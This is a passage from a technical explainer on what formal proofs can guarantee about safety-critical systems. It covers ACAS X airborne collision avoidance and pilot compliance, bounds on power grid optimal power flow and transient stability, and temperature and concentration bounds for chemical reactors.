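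Each safe region has two forms. The first requires the puck to stay clear of the intruder at every future moment, which is convenient for the proof. The second is a set of inequalities about the present positions and speeds, which a computer can check quickly. The two forms have been proved equivalent, so checking the inequalities with simple arithmetic covers infinitely many possible flights.

Like the train proof, this proof leaves the constants as symbols, so the same safe regions apply to later versions of ACAS X or to a different system.

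### Checking the score table

The theorem is about advisories that respect the safe regions, and those in the ACAS X table might not. Jeannin and colleagues therefore compared the table's advisories with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 points for which the table defines scores. They called a point a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition but another available advisory satisfied it.

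With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3 per cent of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples. At the rest, either the table's advisory was provably safe or no available advisory was provably safe. With no delay, 2.4 per cent of the points were counterexamples.

The 97.7 per cent figure includes points at which nothing could be proved safe, so it is not the proportion of encounters in which ACAS X is safe. Jeannin and colleagues counted between 10 and 13 billion of these points in the 2016 paper, depending on what they assumed about the pilot.

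The points are also not a representative sample of flights, because each combination of positions and speeds counts once, however often it occurs. In one counterexample, the ownship climbs at 10,000 ft/min while the aircraft approach each other at 2,350 ft/s, or about 1,400 knots. The developers placed the points closer together where the danger is greater, for example every 50 ft when the difference in altitude is below 400 ft. The percentage of counterexamples therefore depends on which points were chosen. The 2016 check for single advisories covered only the 196 billion points at which the previous output was "clear of conflict", and found counterexamples at about 15 billion of them, or between 7 and 8 per cent.

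Most situations in flight lie between the table's grid points. Interpolation can make an advisory score best in the middle of a cell even if it is not best at any corner, so safe corners do not guarantee a safe cell. Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table and not a verification. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes to the scores in flight.

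### A real fault and many false alarms

One counterexample led to a design change. The ownship was climbing at 3,000 ft/min, and the intruder, 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft higher, was descending at the same rate. If both had continued, they would have passed with more than 1,000 ft of vertical separation. The table gave the advisory "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed at once would have levelled off in the intruder's path, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft would have been 67 ft apart vertically.

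The main cause was that the table estimated inaccurately when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and Jeannin and colleagues report that this led to better timing estimates. However, the developers independently found a very similar bad "do not climb" advisory in their own simulations, so finding this kind of fault did not require a proof. The proof added a systematic search, which produced billions of situations for the developers to sort and use in further simulations.

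Many of these situations were false alarms. In the 2015 model, an advisory counts as safe only if the pilot could follow it forever. In practice, ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it later. When the researchers ran counterexamples through the full system, it resolved many of them by changing the advisory in this way. The system's developers told the researchers that the model's safety condition was too strict.

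The 2016 paper therefore introduced a weaker condition, under which an advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. To check this, Jeannin and colleagues calculated how high and how low the ownship could be when the pilot began to follow the next advisory. They then tested whether the strongest advisory in the same direction, or the strongest reversal, would still keep the aircraft apart.

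The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. These counts are not strictly comparable, because the two checks covered different sets of points. In one remaining counterexample, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 ft above the ownship and descending faster. The table's advisory is for the ownship to maintain its descent. After that, even the strongest descent advisory, 2,500 ft/min, cannot get the ownship out of the way in time. An advisory of "do not descend" would have kept a safe escape possible.

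Some false alarms probably remain, because the new condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For instance, it requires a single follow-on advisory that works for every path the pilot might take first, whereas ACAS X can wait to see what the pilot does before choosing one.

The safe regions could also be used in a runtime monitor. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were discussing with the developers whether a separate component could check each advisory in flight and replace it if necessary. The monitor's guarantee would still depend on straight flight and accurate measurements.

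### When the intruder manoeuvres

The straight-line theorem does not cover an intruder that turns or changes its climb rate. This includes an intruder with its own collision avoidance system, whose pilot may be responding to an advisory at the same moment. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, addressed this with hybrid games, which are hybrid systems in which two independent players make the decisions. One player flies the ownship and tries to keep the aircraft apart. The other flies the intruder and may make any manoeuvre within set limits, including the worst possible one. Even two pilots who are both trying to avoid a collision can choose manoeuvres that conflict.

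In one game, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration as often as it likes, up to a limit. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the ownship has to allow for any acceleration within that limit. The ownship wins by adding the intruder's limit to the acceleration that would have been enough against straight flight. If g/4 was enough and the intruder can reach g/8, the ownship needs 3g/8. The relative climb rate then changes at least as fast as before, whatever the intruder does, so the earlier safe region still applies as long as climb rates are measured relative to the intruder.

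In another game, the intruder can change the closing speed up to a maximum, but it cannot turn round and chase the ownship. The advisory must then be safe at every closing speed the intruder can choose. In the level, head-on example with no pilot delay, the advisory would have to come when the aircraft are about 4,900 ft apart if the closing speed stayed at 800 ft/s, and about 6,100 ft apart if the intruder could raise it to 1,000 ft/s.

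Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a result that combines changes in the intruder's climb rate with follow-on advisories. The intruder cannot change both its climb rate and the closing speed in any of their games, so even these theorems do not cover an intruder that manoeuvres freely.

The extra coverage depends on the ownship being able to accelerate harder than the intruder, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The simplest game with vertical manoeuvres also sets no limit on how fast the ownship can climb. In its strategy, the ownship keeps accelerating to cancel out the intruder's possible acceleration, and at g/8 this would add about 4,800 ft/min to its climb rate in 20 seconds. The strongest ACAS X climb advisory is for a total climb rate of 2,500 ft/min.

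The straight-line proof shows that every response that complies with the advisory is safe. The theorem about the games is also weaker in this respect, because it shows only that at least one safe response always exists, and the pilot has to choose it. A pilot told to climb at 1,500 ft/min may accelerate at g/4, as ACAS X assumes, when the winning strategy requires more. The games also leave out the pilot's reaction time, which accounted for 4,000 of the 8,900 ft in the example.

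The proofs are also harder. The proof for the basic game took 163 steps and 18 seconds to check, while the one for a manoeuvring intruder and follow-on advisories took 2,782 steps and 23 minutes. Most of this increase comes from the follow-on advisories, since the proof that included them but assumed an intruder in straight flight was even longer. Cleaveland and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the score table, so their theorems identify advice that leaves a way to avoid a collision with some manoeuvring intruders, but not how often ACAS X gives such advice.

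### Do pilots follow the advisories?

All of the safe regions hold only if the pilot follows the advisory. Crews already receive similar advisories from TCAS, so there is some evidence of how often they comply. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, that used radar data from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38 per cent of the advisories. In 58 per cent of cases they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), puts the opposite manoeuvres alone at 34 per cent.

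Pilots were particularly poor at following "climb" and "descend" advisories, the kind in the example above. According to FlightGlobal, they never followed more than 30 per cent of these correctly, even when the advisory lasted 12 seconds or longer. About half the pilots did not reach the required climb or descent rate.

Some of the poor responses were only late. Drozdowski and Michalski found that compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, although pilots were still not flying almost a third of the advisories correctly. Twelve seconds is far longer than the five that the ACAS X model allows. In the example, even a pilot who flew level for those 12 seconds would need the advisory at about 14,500 ft instead of 8,900 ft.

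These figures show that the theorem's assumption about pilots often fails, but they are not probabilities of collision. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, notes that it did not examine why pilots failed to comply. Some may have had a good reason, such as a clear view of the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL also acknowledged that the study was not well suited to determining directly whether incorrect responses made flights less safe.

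How often pilots fail to comply depends partly on how we define compliance. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of experimental runs, but that on average they complied for 96.6 per cent of the time an advisory lasted. A short lapse may decide the outcome of some encounters but not others, so neither number can replace the proof's assumption that pilots comply.

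In the same study, training improved compliance. Automatic responses raised the rate of full compliance but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the intruder's altitude. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow TCAS advisories by using the autopilot and the flight director, which displays guidance to the pilot.

Better responses don't help when the system is off. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that some aircraft fly every day in core European airspace with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that warns of traffic but doesn't advise pilots to climb or descend. Air traffic control may also give pilots instructions that conflict with TCAS, as happened before the Überlingen collision in 2002.

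### ACAS X in 2026

Regulators now allow airlines to use ACAS X, but it has not replaced TCAS. The US equipment standard for the airliner version took effect in February 2020. An undated FAA presentation reports that nobody had yet applied for or received certification under that standard, and that a revised one was under review. *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, proposes rules to allow the system.

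FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that US and European regulators had acted by January 2026 to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. Congress had not yet enacted a proposed law that would require the FAA to plan for the system's widespread adoption. ACAS X therefore has no long service record comparable to that of the software on Paris Metro line 14.

TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X withhold climb and descend advisories close to the ground, where the Washington collision of January 2025 happened. A safe region gives no protection there, because the system will not issue a climb or descend advisory even if the region contains a suitable one.

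In November 2026, US lawmakers agreed to require equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). Congress still had to approve the deal, and the Senate's version would give operators until the end of 2031 to comply (UA.News, *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment*, 2026). The requirement would give crews more information about nearby traffic, but it does not concern the ACAS X score table or how pilots respond to its advisories.

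## Which guarantees do a power grid's equations support?

Engineers know the physics of an electricity grid about as well as that of a braking train. But operators cannot make a grid safe by stopping it, because a blackout is the accident they are trying to prevent. The safety specification is therefore a set of limits that must hold while the grid runs. For example, voltages typically have to stay within 10 per cent of nominal, and lines have to stay cool enough not to sag.

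A proof about a power grid can establish one of three things. The first is whether an operating point (a setting of the generators and the voltages that result) is feasible, meaning that it obeys the laws of physics and respects every limit. The second is how much more an operating point costs than the cheapest feasible one. The tightest bounds are on this cost difference, though it matters least for safety. The third is whether the grid would survive a fault such as a short circuit.

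### The power flow equations

In an alternating-current (AC) grid, the voltage at every node, such as a power station or substation, rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. The nodes share a frequency but not their exact timing, and the phase angle between two nodes measures how far one is ahead of the other in the cycle. Power flows from the node that is ahead to the one that is behind. If a line has negligible resistance, it carries

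P = P_max sin δ,

where δ is the phase angle between its ends and P_max is its transfer limit. With a limit of 2 units, an angle of 30° carries 1 unit, and so does an angle of 150°. No angle carries 2.1 units. Even for one line, then, the equation can have two solutions or none.

Coffrin, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2015), in *The QC Relaxation*, derive the equations for a whole network from Kirchhoff's current law, Ohm's law and the definition of electrical power. The flow from node 1 into a line to node 2 is

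S₁₂ = Y*(V₁V₁* − V₁V₂*).

Each V is a complex number giving a voltage's size and phase angle, Y is how easily the line conducts, and the star means the complex conjugate. S combines active power, which does useful work, with reactive power, which flows back and forth and affects the voltages. At every node, the outgoing flows must add up to generation minus demand.

A widely used shortcut, the "DC" model, makes these equations linear. *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations* (Keskin, 2026) lists its assumptions: all voltages have their nominal size, lines have no resistance, and phase angles are so small that sin δ is about δ. The last assumption causes an error of 0.5 per cent at 10° and almost 5 per cent at 30°. The DC model is fast, but it leaves out some operating points that the real equations allow. It is therefore not an over-approximation, and its results are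 not bounds, though they may be accurate.

### A proved lower bound on cost

The optimal power flow problem is to find the cheapest generator settings that satisfy the AC equations and all the limits. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Babaeinejadsarookolaee, Christie and colleagues (2019), in *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms*, note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks without loops. Ordinary solvers usually find an operating point that no small change can improve, but a very different one might be cheaper. Gopinath, Hijazi and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Global Optimality of ACOPF Solutions*, study a nine-node network with four such points.

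Coffrin and colleagues show that the difficulty comes entirely from the products of voltages. They give each product its own symbol: W₁₁ for V₁V₁*, W₂₂ for V₂V₂* and W₁₂ for V₁V₂*. The power flows are linear in these new quantities, but physics requires that

|W₁₂|² = W₁₁W₂₂.

The second-order cone (SOC) relaxation replaces the equals sign with "less than or equal to". If both voltages have size 1, for instance, the original equation requires W₁₂ to lie on a circle of radius 1, and the relaxation also allows every point inside the circle. The enlarged set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally the cheapest.

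Every real operating point is still in the enlarged set, so the cheapest point in the set costs no more than the cheapest real one. Its cost is therefore a proven lower bound. If an operator's plan costs $100,000 an hour and the lower bound is $99,000, no feasible plan can save more than 1 per cent. The difference between the two costs, divided by the cost of the plan, is called the optimality gap. The bound holds whether the plan comes from an ordinary solver or from a neural network trained to solve the problem quickly.

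Other relaxations are tighter. The semidefinite (SDP) relaxation requires the products for all nodes to fit together as one matrix, which also restricts what can happen around a loop. The quadratic convex (QC) relaxation adds bounds on the sines and cosines of the phase angles, so narrower limits on those angles can make it tighter. Coffrin and colleagues prove that QC is at least as tight as SOC, and that neither QC nor SDP is always tighter than the other.

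The smallest example has three nodes, and its cheapest operating point costs $5,812 an hour. The SOC bound is 1.32 per cent below that cost, the QC bound 1.24 per cent and the SDP bound 0.39 per cent. Limiting the phase angles to 18° raises the cost to $5,992 and changes the gaps to 4.28 per cent for SOC, 1.24 per cent for QC and 2.06 per cent for SDP, which makes QC the tightest. A slower solver confirmed that both operating points are the cheapest possible, so the gaps come entirely from looseness in the relaxations.

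### How large are the gaps?

The Power Grid Library (PGLib) is a collection of test networks with between 3 and 30,000 nodes. Babaeinejadsarookolaee and colleagues measured the SOC gap on 57 of them under typical conditions and in two deliberately harder versions. One version raises demand until the network is congested, and the other tightens the phase-angle limits as far as possible.

| Conditions | Networks with a gap over 10% | Worst gap |
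|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3 | 18.84% |
| Congested | 15 | 44.61% |
| Strict angle limits | 3 | 21.53% |

Under typical conditions, 52 of the 57 gaps are below 3 per cent. A large gap may mean that the relaxation is loose or that the solver missed a cheaper operating point, and a tighter relaxation can show which. The 18.84 per cent gap is for a 30-node network, for which *Inexact Convex Relaxations for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2019) reports a QC gap of 10.78 per cent and an SDP gap that rounds to zero. The solver had therefore found a practically optimal operating point, and the gap came from the looseness of the SOC relaxation.

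SDP does not always give a tight bound. In tests by Coffrin and colleagues, its gap was sometimes as large as 30 per cent, and it took 10 to 100 times as long as the simpler methods. Of 53 difficult networks, the solver failed to converge on eight and ran out of memory on three more.

Gopinath and colleagues reduce such gaps by tightening the limits on each variable. Suppose a plan costing $100,000 an hour is already known. The program calculates the lowest and highest values each variable can take in the relaxed model without exceeding that cost. Any cheaper plan must lie within these ranges, so the program can discard all other values. The narrower ranges tighten the relaxation, which may narrow the ranges further. With this method, the gap was below 1 per cent on all 48 PGLib cases they tried, none with more than 300 nodes. Most needed no tightening, but one congested network with 162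 nodes took four and a half hours on a cluster of 12 machines. More recent work, such as *Strengthening AC optimal power flow relaxation through offline bound tightening* (2026), does the tightening in advance.

Much larger networks need a method that takes less computation. Bienstock and Villagra (2025), in *Advanced Cutting-Plane Algorithms for ACOPF*, surround the curved relaxed set with flat faces. They solve the resulting linear problem and, if the solution lies outside the curved set, add another face that cuts it off. On a network with 78,484 nodes, this gave a bound within 0.93 per cent of the best known cost. It took about two minutes on a personal computer, with some of the faces calculated beforehand.

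*EPIGRIDS* (2026) reports similar results for synthetic models of US grids. The SOC and QC bounds were between 0.08 per cent (Florida) and 0.98 per cent (the Eastern grid) below the cost of the AC solution. In the Western grid model, replacing the generator limits in the released data with the true limits lowered the cost by 2.0 per cent. Incorrect data can therefore matter more than the gap between the bounds and the AC cost.

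### When a lower bound is not proved

A relaxation gives a sound bound only if the computer solves it correctly. Bienstock and Villagra warn that SDP solvers, which work with rounded numbers, can return invalid bounds, and cite earlier papers that reported such cases. This is one reason they prefer linear problems, which have more mature solvers.

The relaxed set must also contain every real operating point. When reliable limits on phase angles are missing, Keskin estimates them from random samples. This tightens the QC relaxation, but the sampled range can leave out an operating point that no sample reached, possibly the cheapest one. Keskin also replaces the limit on each line's current with a stricter one that is easier to compute. Both steps may be reasonable in practice, but a bound that depends on them is an estimate.

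### Networks without loops

Sometimes the relaxation is exact, meaning its cheapest point is a real operating point and the gap is zero. This is easiest to achieve on networks without loops, called tree-shaped networks, which is how local distribution networks usually operate.

Coffrin and colleagues show that we can also write the SOC relaxation in terms of current. In this form, an inequality allows a line to carry more current than its voltage and power flow imply, and so to lose more power as heat. Wasting power normally costs money, so the cheapest relaxed solution avoids it, and the inequality becomes an equality on every line. In a tree network, we can then recover a real operating point by starting at one node and working outwards, using each line to set the phase angle of the next node. In a network with loops, the angle differences around each loop would also have to add up to zero,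 and the SOC relaxation does not enforce this.

The theorems about trees therefore need conditions under which wasting power never lowers the cost. They typically assume that cost rises with generation and that certain limits, such as the upper limits on voltage, do not affect the solution. If solar panels at the end of a street push the voltage up to its limit, the relaxed model can lower the voltage by adding losses that a real cable would not have, and its bound on cost is then too low.

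The SDP relaxation can be inexact even on a very small tree. Gopinath and colleagues removed one line from their nine-node network to make it a tree, and the SDP gap was still 5.33 per cent.

### Is there a feasible operating point?

A relaxation can prove that a demand is impossible to meet. It enlarges the set of allowed operating points, so if even the enlarged set is empty, no real operating point exists. Babaeinejadsarookolaee and colleagues found two older test networks on which solvers had failed because the data allowed no solution.

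A convex relaxation can prove that no feasible operating point exists, but it cannot prove that one does, because the point it finds may violate the AC power flow equations. This can happen even when the optimality gap is small. On a 39-node PGLib network, *Inexact Convex Relaxations for AC Optimal Power Flow* reports a gap of 0.01 per cent for the semidefinite (SDP) relaxation, but the relaxed solution was 14 per cent away from satisfying the AC equations by the paper's measure. Such a solution gives an operator a lower bound on the cost of electricity but does not show how to set the generators.

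To prove feasibility, we need an inner approximation, a set that contains only feasible points but may miss others. *Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets* (2018) constructs such sets, called convex restrictions. Every combination of generation and demand in a convex restriction has a solution to the AC equations that respects the limits.

For the single line above, we can prove that a solution exists without calculating it. Suppose the phase angle may not exceed 30°. The line carries nothing at 0° and 1 unit at 30°. The flow changes continuously in between, so for any load from 0 to 1 unit, some angle within the limit delivers it.

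For a network, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem can likewise show that a solution exists. We rewrite the equations as a calculation that takes in a set of voltages and angles and returns another, so that a solution is any set the calculation returns unchanged. We then look for a box, meaning a range for each voltage and angle, such that the calculation takes every point in the box to a point in the box. The theorem guarantees that this box contains a solution. If every point in the box is within the limits, the solution is too.

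*Feasible Path Identification in Optimal Power Flow with Sequential Convex Restriction* (2019) extends the theorem to limits on line flows. The main calculation inverts one matrix at an operating point already known to work. Because the restricted set is convex, an operator can move in a straight line from that point to any other in the set without breaking a limit on the way.

An inner approximation may be too small. *Constructing Convex Inner Approximations of Steady-State Security Regions* (2017) finds such approximations by solving an optimisation problem, and any solution, even a suboptimal one, gives a valid region. If the expected range of demand fits inside the region, the operating point is provably robust. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive unless a relaxation shows that some of that demand cannot be met.

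### Millions of customers as one number

The expected range of demand depends on what people do. The PGLib model represents demand at each node as a fixed number, although a node may serve thousands of households that switch appliances on and off.

This works because independent choices largely cancel out. Suppose a household uses 1 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kW, so its use at any moment is almost unpredictable. If a million such households act independently, their total demand averages 1,000 MW with a standard deviation of only 1 MW, or 0.1 per cent of the average. For a substation that serves 10,000 of them, the standard deviation is 1 per cent of the average.

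A hot afternoon makes many customers turn on their air conditioning at once, so their demand is not independent. An error in the weather forecast affects them all in the same direction and does not cancel out. Grid operators therefore can't calculate the uncertainty from household behaviour alone, and instead measure it by comparing past forecasts with actual demand.

Suppose that on a hypothetical grid, demand has stayed within 3 per cent of the forecast in 99.9 per cent of hours. For a forecast of 1,000 MW, the disturbance bound is 970 to 1,030 MW. An operator can check whether this range fits inside a convex restriction and keep enough generators in reserve to cover it. Although the restriction is proved, the range is statistical, like the confidence levels in ETCS, so demand would still fall outside it for about nine hours a year.

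This approach needs no model of any individual customer, but it assumes that customers will keep behaving roughly as they did when the errors were measured. If a million car chargers started responding to the same price signal, the old record would underestimate the error. A bound on the total also isn't enough to check each line, because local errors can be proportionally larger.

### How long can a fault last?

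The power flow equations describe a grid in a steady state. A short circuit disturbs this state within a fraction of a second, and whether the grid recovers depends on the motion of its generators.

Suppose a power station supplies a large grid through a line that can carry at most twice the generator's rated power. When the generator delivers its rated power, its phase angle is therefore 30° ahead of the grid's. During a fault the line carries no power, but the turbine keeps driving the generator, which speeds up and moves further ahead. After protective equipment clears the fault, the line can pull the generator back if the angle has not grown too large.

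The motion follows the swing equation, which is Newton's second law for a rotating machine:

(2H/ω) × (acceleration of δ) = P_in − P_out.

P_in is the power from the turbine and P_out is the power the line carries away. For a 50 Hz grid, ω is 2π × 50, or about 314 radians per second. H is the inertia constant, here 5 seconds, so the spinning generator stores as much energy as it delivers in five seconds at rated power. During the fault, P_out is zero and the angle accelerates at 314/10, or 31.4 radians per second squared.

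After the fault, the line carries 2 sin δ. When δ is between 30° and 150°, this is more than the turbine's 1 unit, so the generator slows down. Beyond 150°, the line carries less than 1 unit, and the generator speeds up again and falls out of step with the grid. To stay in step, it must lose all its extra speed before δ reaches 150°.

On a graph of power against angle, the energy that the generator gains during the fault is the area of a rectangle with height 1, from 30° to the angle δ_c at which the fault clears. The most it can lose afterwards is the area between the curve 2 sin δ and the line at height 1, from δ_c to 150°. At the critical angle, the two areas are equal:

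δ_c − π/6 = 2 cos δ_c + √3 − (5π/6 − δ_c).

The δ_c terms cancel, leaving cos δ_c = (2π/3 − √3)/2, or about 0.181, so the critical angle is about 79.6°. The generator has to move 49.6°, or 0.865 radians, to reach that angle. At 31.4 radians per second squared, this takes √(2 × 0.865/31.4), or about 0.23 seconds.

This equal-area criterion gives the exact limit for the model, with no slack, but the limit depends on the constants:

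- If the inertia constant is 2.5 seconds instead of 5, the time falls to 0.17 seconds.
- If clearing the fault means disconnecting one of several parallel lines, so that the transfer limit drops from 2 to 1.5, it falls to 0.18 seconds.

The model also leaves out damping, which takes energy out of the swing. This omission is conservative, like leaving out resistance in the train model. But the model also assumes that the rest of the grid is too large for the fault to disturb, and that assumption may not be conservative.

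### Certificates for many generators

With several generators there is no single curve to draw, but the argument about energy still works. For the one generator, the quantity

E = (H/ω) × (speed of δ)² − δ − 2 cos δ

stays constant after the fault. The first term is kinetic energy, and the others act like the height of a landscape with a valley at 30° and a ridge at 150°. If E is below the height of the ridge when the fault clears, and the generator is still on the valley's side, it cannot get over. This is an invariant, just like the one for the bouncing ball.

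The energy landscape of a network of generators has many dimensions and many passes out of the valley. A standard method finds the lowest pass, called the closest unstable equilibrium point, and certifies every state in the valley with less energy than that pass. This is sound but can be very conservative, because a fault may push the generators towards a much higher pass. If the lowest pass is 1 unit above the valley floor and the pass in the fault's direction is 3 units above it, the method certifies only a third of the energy that the grid could withstand. The energy gained during a fault grows roughly with the square of its duration, so the certified clearing time would be about 58 per cent of the true one.

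Vu and Turitsyn (2014), in *Lyapunov Functions Family Approach to Transient Stability Assessment*, reduce this slack by replacing the physical energy with other Lyapunov functions, which are quantities that decrease as a system moves back towards its resting state. These functions have to decrease only within a limited region around that state, so there are more of them to choose from, but the proof must also show that the grid does not leave the region. A computer can find the functions with semidefinite programming, the same kind of optimisation as in the SDP relaxation.

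Vu and Turitsyn show that their functions can certify a larger set of starting states than the method based on the lowest pass, and demonstrate the approach on several standard test systems. They can also adapt the function to the grid's state after a particular fault. A state that no function certifies may still be safe, so engineers have to simulate it.

### Any single component may fail

Grid operators follow a rule called N−1, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one component, such as a line or a generator. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 100 MW, supply a town that needs 150 MW. Together they can meet the demand, but if one fails, the other is overloaded. Under the rule, the lines may supply only 100 MW between them.

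The rule gives operators a finite list of equipment failures to check. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 cases. Checking every pair of failures would involve about 50 million cases, and most operators do not plan for all of them. The guarantee therefore assumes that failures come one at a time, with enough time in between to adjust the grid. It does not cover a cascade in which each loss causes the next, as in the 2025 Iberian blackout.

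The PGLib benchmark omits this rule, which Babaeinejadsarookolaee and colleagues list among the extensions that industrial studies need, along with switches, adjustable transformers and separate limits for short overloads. The test networks are largely synthetic, because real network data are sensitive. The gaps below 1 per cent therefore show that the relaxations can be tight on large networks, but they don't measure how close any working grid is to its cheapest secure operating point.

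### When software replaces spinning machines

In the equal-area example, inertia comes from a heavy rotor that obeys Newton's laws. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose response to a disturbance depends largely on their control software. A grid-following inverter measures the grid's voltage and adjusts its current to match. A grid-forming inverter sets its own voltage and supports the frequency, as a conventional generator does.

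Kirchhoff's and Ohm's laws still hold for the lines, but the swing equation no longer describes every source of power. *Cluster-Based Distributed Small-Signal Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Inverter Networks* (2026) notes that stability margins in grids dominated by inverters can be sensitive to how individual inverters are controlled. Engineers can program an inverter to imitate a rotor with an inertia constant of 5 seconds, but that constant is a software setting that an update could change.

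Inverters also have to limit their current to protect their electronics. As a simplification, suppose an inverter replaces the generator in the example and behaves identically, except that it never delivers more than 1.2 units of power. After a fault, it can shed its extra energy only slowly, and the critical clearing time falls from 0.23 to about 0.15 seconds, so a proof that ignored the limiter would be unsound. *Quantitative Stability Region Estimation of Grid-Forming Inverters with Current Limiting* (2026) addresses this problem with an energy function that switches according to the inverter's state, which makes the model a hybrid system.

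Tang, Zhao and Zhang (2026) derive an energy function for grids that contain both kinds of inverter in *Local Energy Function-Based Power System Transient Stability Analysis*. The function gives a critical energy, as in the classical method, and accounts for the combined damping from all the inverters. They find that stability suffers if the grid-forming inverters provide too little damping. Ignoring damping is a safe simplification for a conventional generator, but a proof for these grids must also establish the damping.

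Another approach is to set a condition for each device, or for each group of devices, such that the whole grid is stable if all of them meet it. In *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (2026), engineers can choose the size of the groups to match the way the network is organised. The paper's certificates concern small-signal stability, meaning recovery from disturbances small enough that the equations are nearly linear. They therefore do not show that the grid would survive a short circuit. Such conditions can also depend on the operating point, in which case engineers have to recheck them when the flows in the network change.

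## How tightly can a chemical process be bounded?

A chemical reactor can overheat even after operators stop feeding it, because the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. Many industrial reactions release heat, and most reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the cooling cannot keep up, the reaction gets hotter and faster, which engineers call a thermal runaway. A typical safety specification therefore sets a temperature that the vessel must never exceed.

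### A temperature limit from energy conservation

The simplest bound on temperature does not depend on how fast the chemicals react. Assume that all of the reactant is used up and that no heat escapes. All the heat then goes into warming the mixture, whose temperature rises by

ΔT = cq/C.

The adiabatic temperature rise is cq/C, where c is the number of moles of reactant in each kilogram of mixture, q is the heat released per mole of reactant, and C is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of the mixture by one degree.

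Hydrogen peroxide, for example, releases about 98 kJ per mole when it breaks down into water and oxygen. A 10 per cent solution contains 2.94 moles per kilogram and has a heat capacity of about 4 kJ per kilogram per degree, so complete breakdown can raise its temperature by at most 72 °C. A solution that starts at 20 °C therefore cannot heat itself above 92 °C. A catalyst can shorten the time this takes from days to seconds, but it does not change the limit.

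The bound is sound only if the calculation includes every reaction that can occur. The formula leaves out the heat from a second reaction that starts only at high temperature, like the one in the fatal T2 Laboratories explosion of 2007. Limiting the temperature also does not limit the pressure. Each kilogram of the peroxide solution gives off about 35 litres of oxygen, which could burst a closed tank at a temperature well below 92 °C.

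For a large vessel that has lost its cooling, the bound can be close to the real temperature, because a large vessel loses heat slowly. The bound is much too high if operators add the peroxide gradually and most of it reacts on arrival. If the mixture never contains more than 0.3 moles of unreacted peroxide per kilogram, the temperature can rise by at most about 7 °C after the feed stops. But to prove that the concentration stays that low, engineers need to bound it over time, and that bound does depend on the reaction rates.

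### Why separate bounds go wrong

Consider a substance A that turns into B, while B turns back into A. The equations are

dA/dt = −k₁A + k₂B and dB/dt = k₁A − k₂B.

The vessel starts with 1 unit of A and no B. Engineers know only that each rate constant, k₁ and k₂, lies between 1 and 2 per minute.

The method of differential inequalities bounds the concentrations without solving the equations for every possible pair of constants. It constructs an upper and a lower curve for each substance. The upper curve for A must always rise at least as fast as A's concentration could if it were on the curve. The concentration then can't cross the curve, because it would have to be rising faster than the curve at the moment of crossing.

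The fastest possible rise in A occurs when A turns into B as slowly as possible (k₁ = 1), B turns back as fast as possible (k₂ = 2), and there is as much B as its own upper curve allows. The upper curve for B uses the opposite constants, k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1. Solving the equations for the two curves gives an upper bound on A of

(e^t + e^(−3t))/2.

This bound is about 10 units after three minutes, although the vessel only ever contains 1 unit of material, so it is correct but too loose to be useful. The calculation assumes that A turns into B slowly when bounding A and quickly when bounding B, so the two upper bounds add up to about 20 units after three minutes.

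The total of A and B never changes, so we can replace B with 1 − A. The steepest possible rise in A is then −A + 2(1 − A), or 2 − 3A, and the upper bound becomes

2/3 + e^(−3t)/3.

The bound settles at 2/3, the amount of A left at equilibrium when k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2. A reaction with those constants follows the bound exactly from the start, so no tighter bound is possible at any time. The bound also holds if the constants drift within their ranges during the reaction.

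The conservation law follows from the two original equations, so it adds no new information about the reaction. It helps because the calculation would otherwise lose the relationship between A and B. *Advances in Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems* (Shen, 2019) gives a simpler example of this problem using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x² − x between −1 and 1, but puts the same expression written as x(x − 1) between −1 and 0. The results differ because the calculation treats each appearance of x as if it could vary independently.

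### Turning the idea into an algorithm

In *Tight, efficient bounds on the solutions of chemical kinetics models* (2010), Scott and Barton built conservation laws into the calculation of bounds for general reaction networks. In their case studies, the bounds were nearly always significantly tighter than those from a similar method without the laws, and the extra computation was negligible. In *Bounds on the reachable sets of nonlinear control systems* (2013), they extended the approach beyond chemistry.

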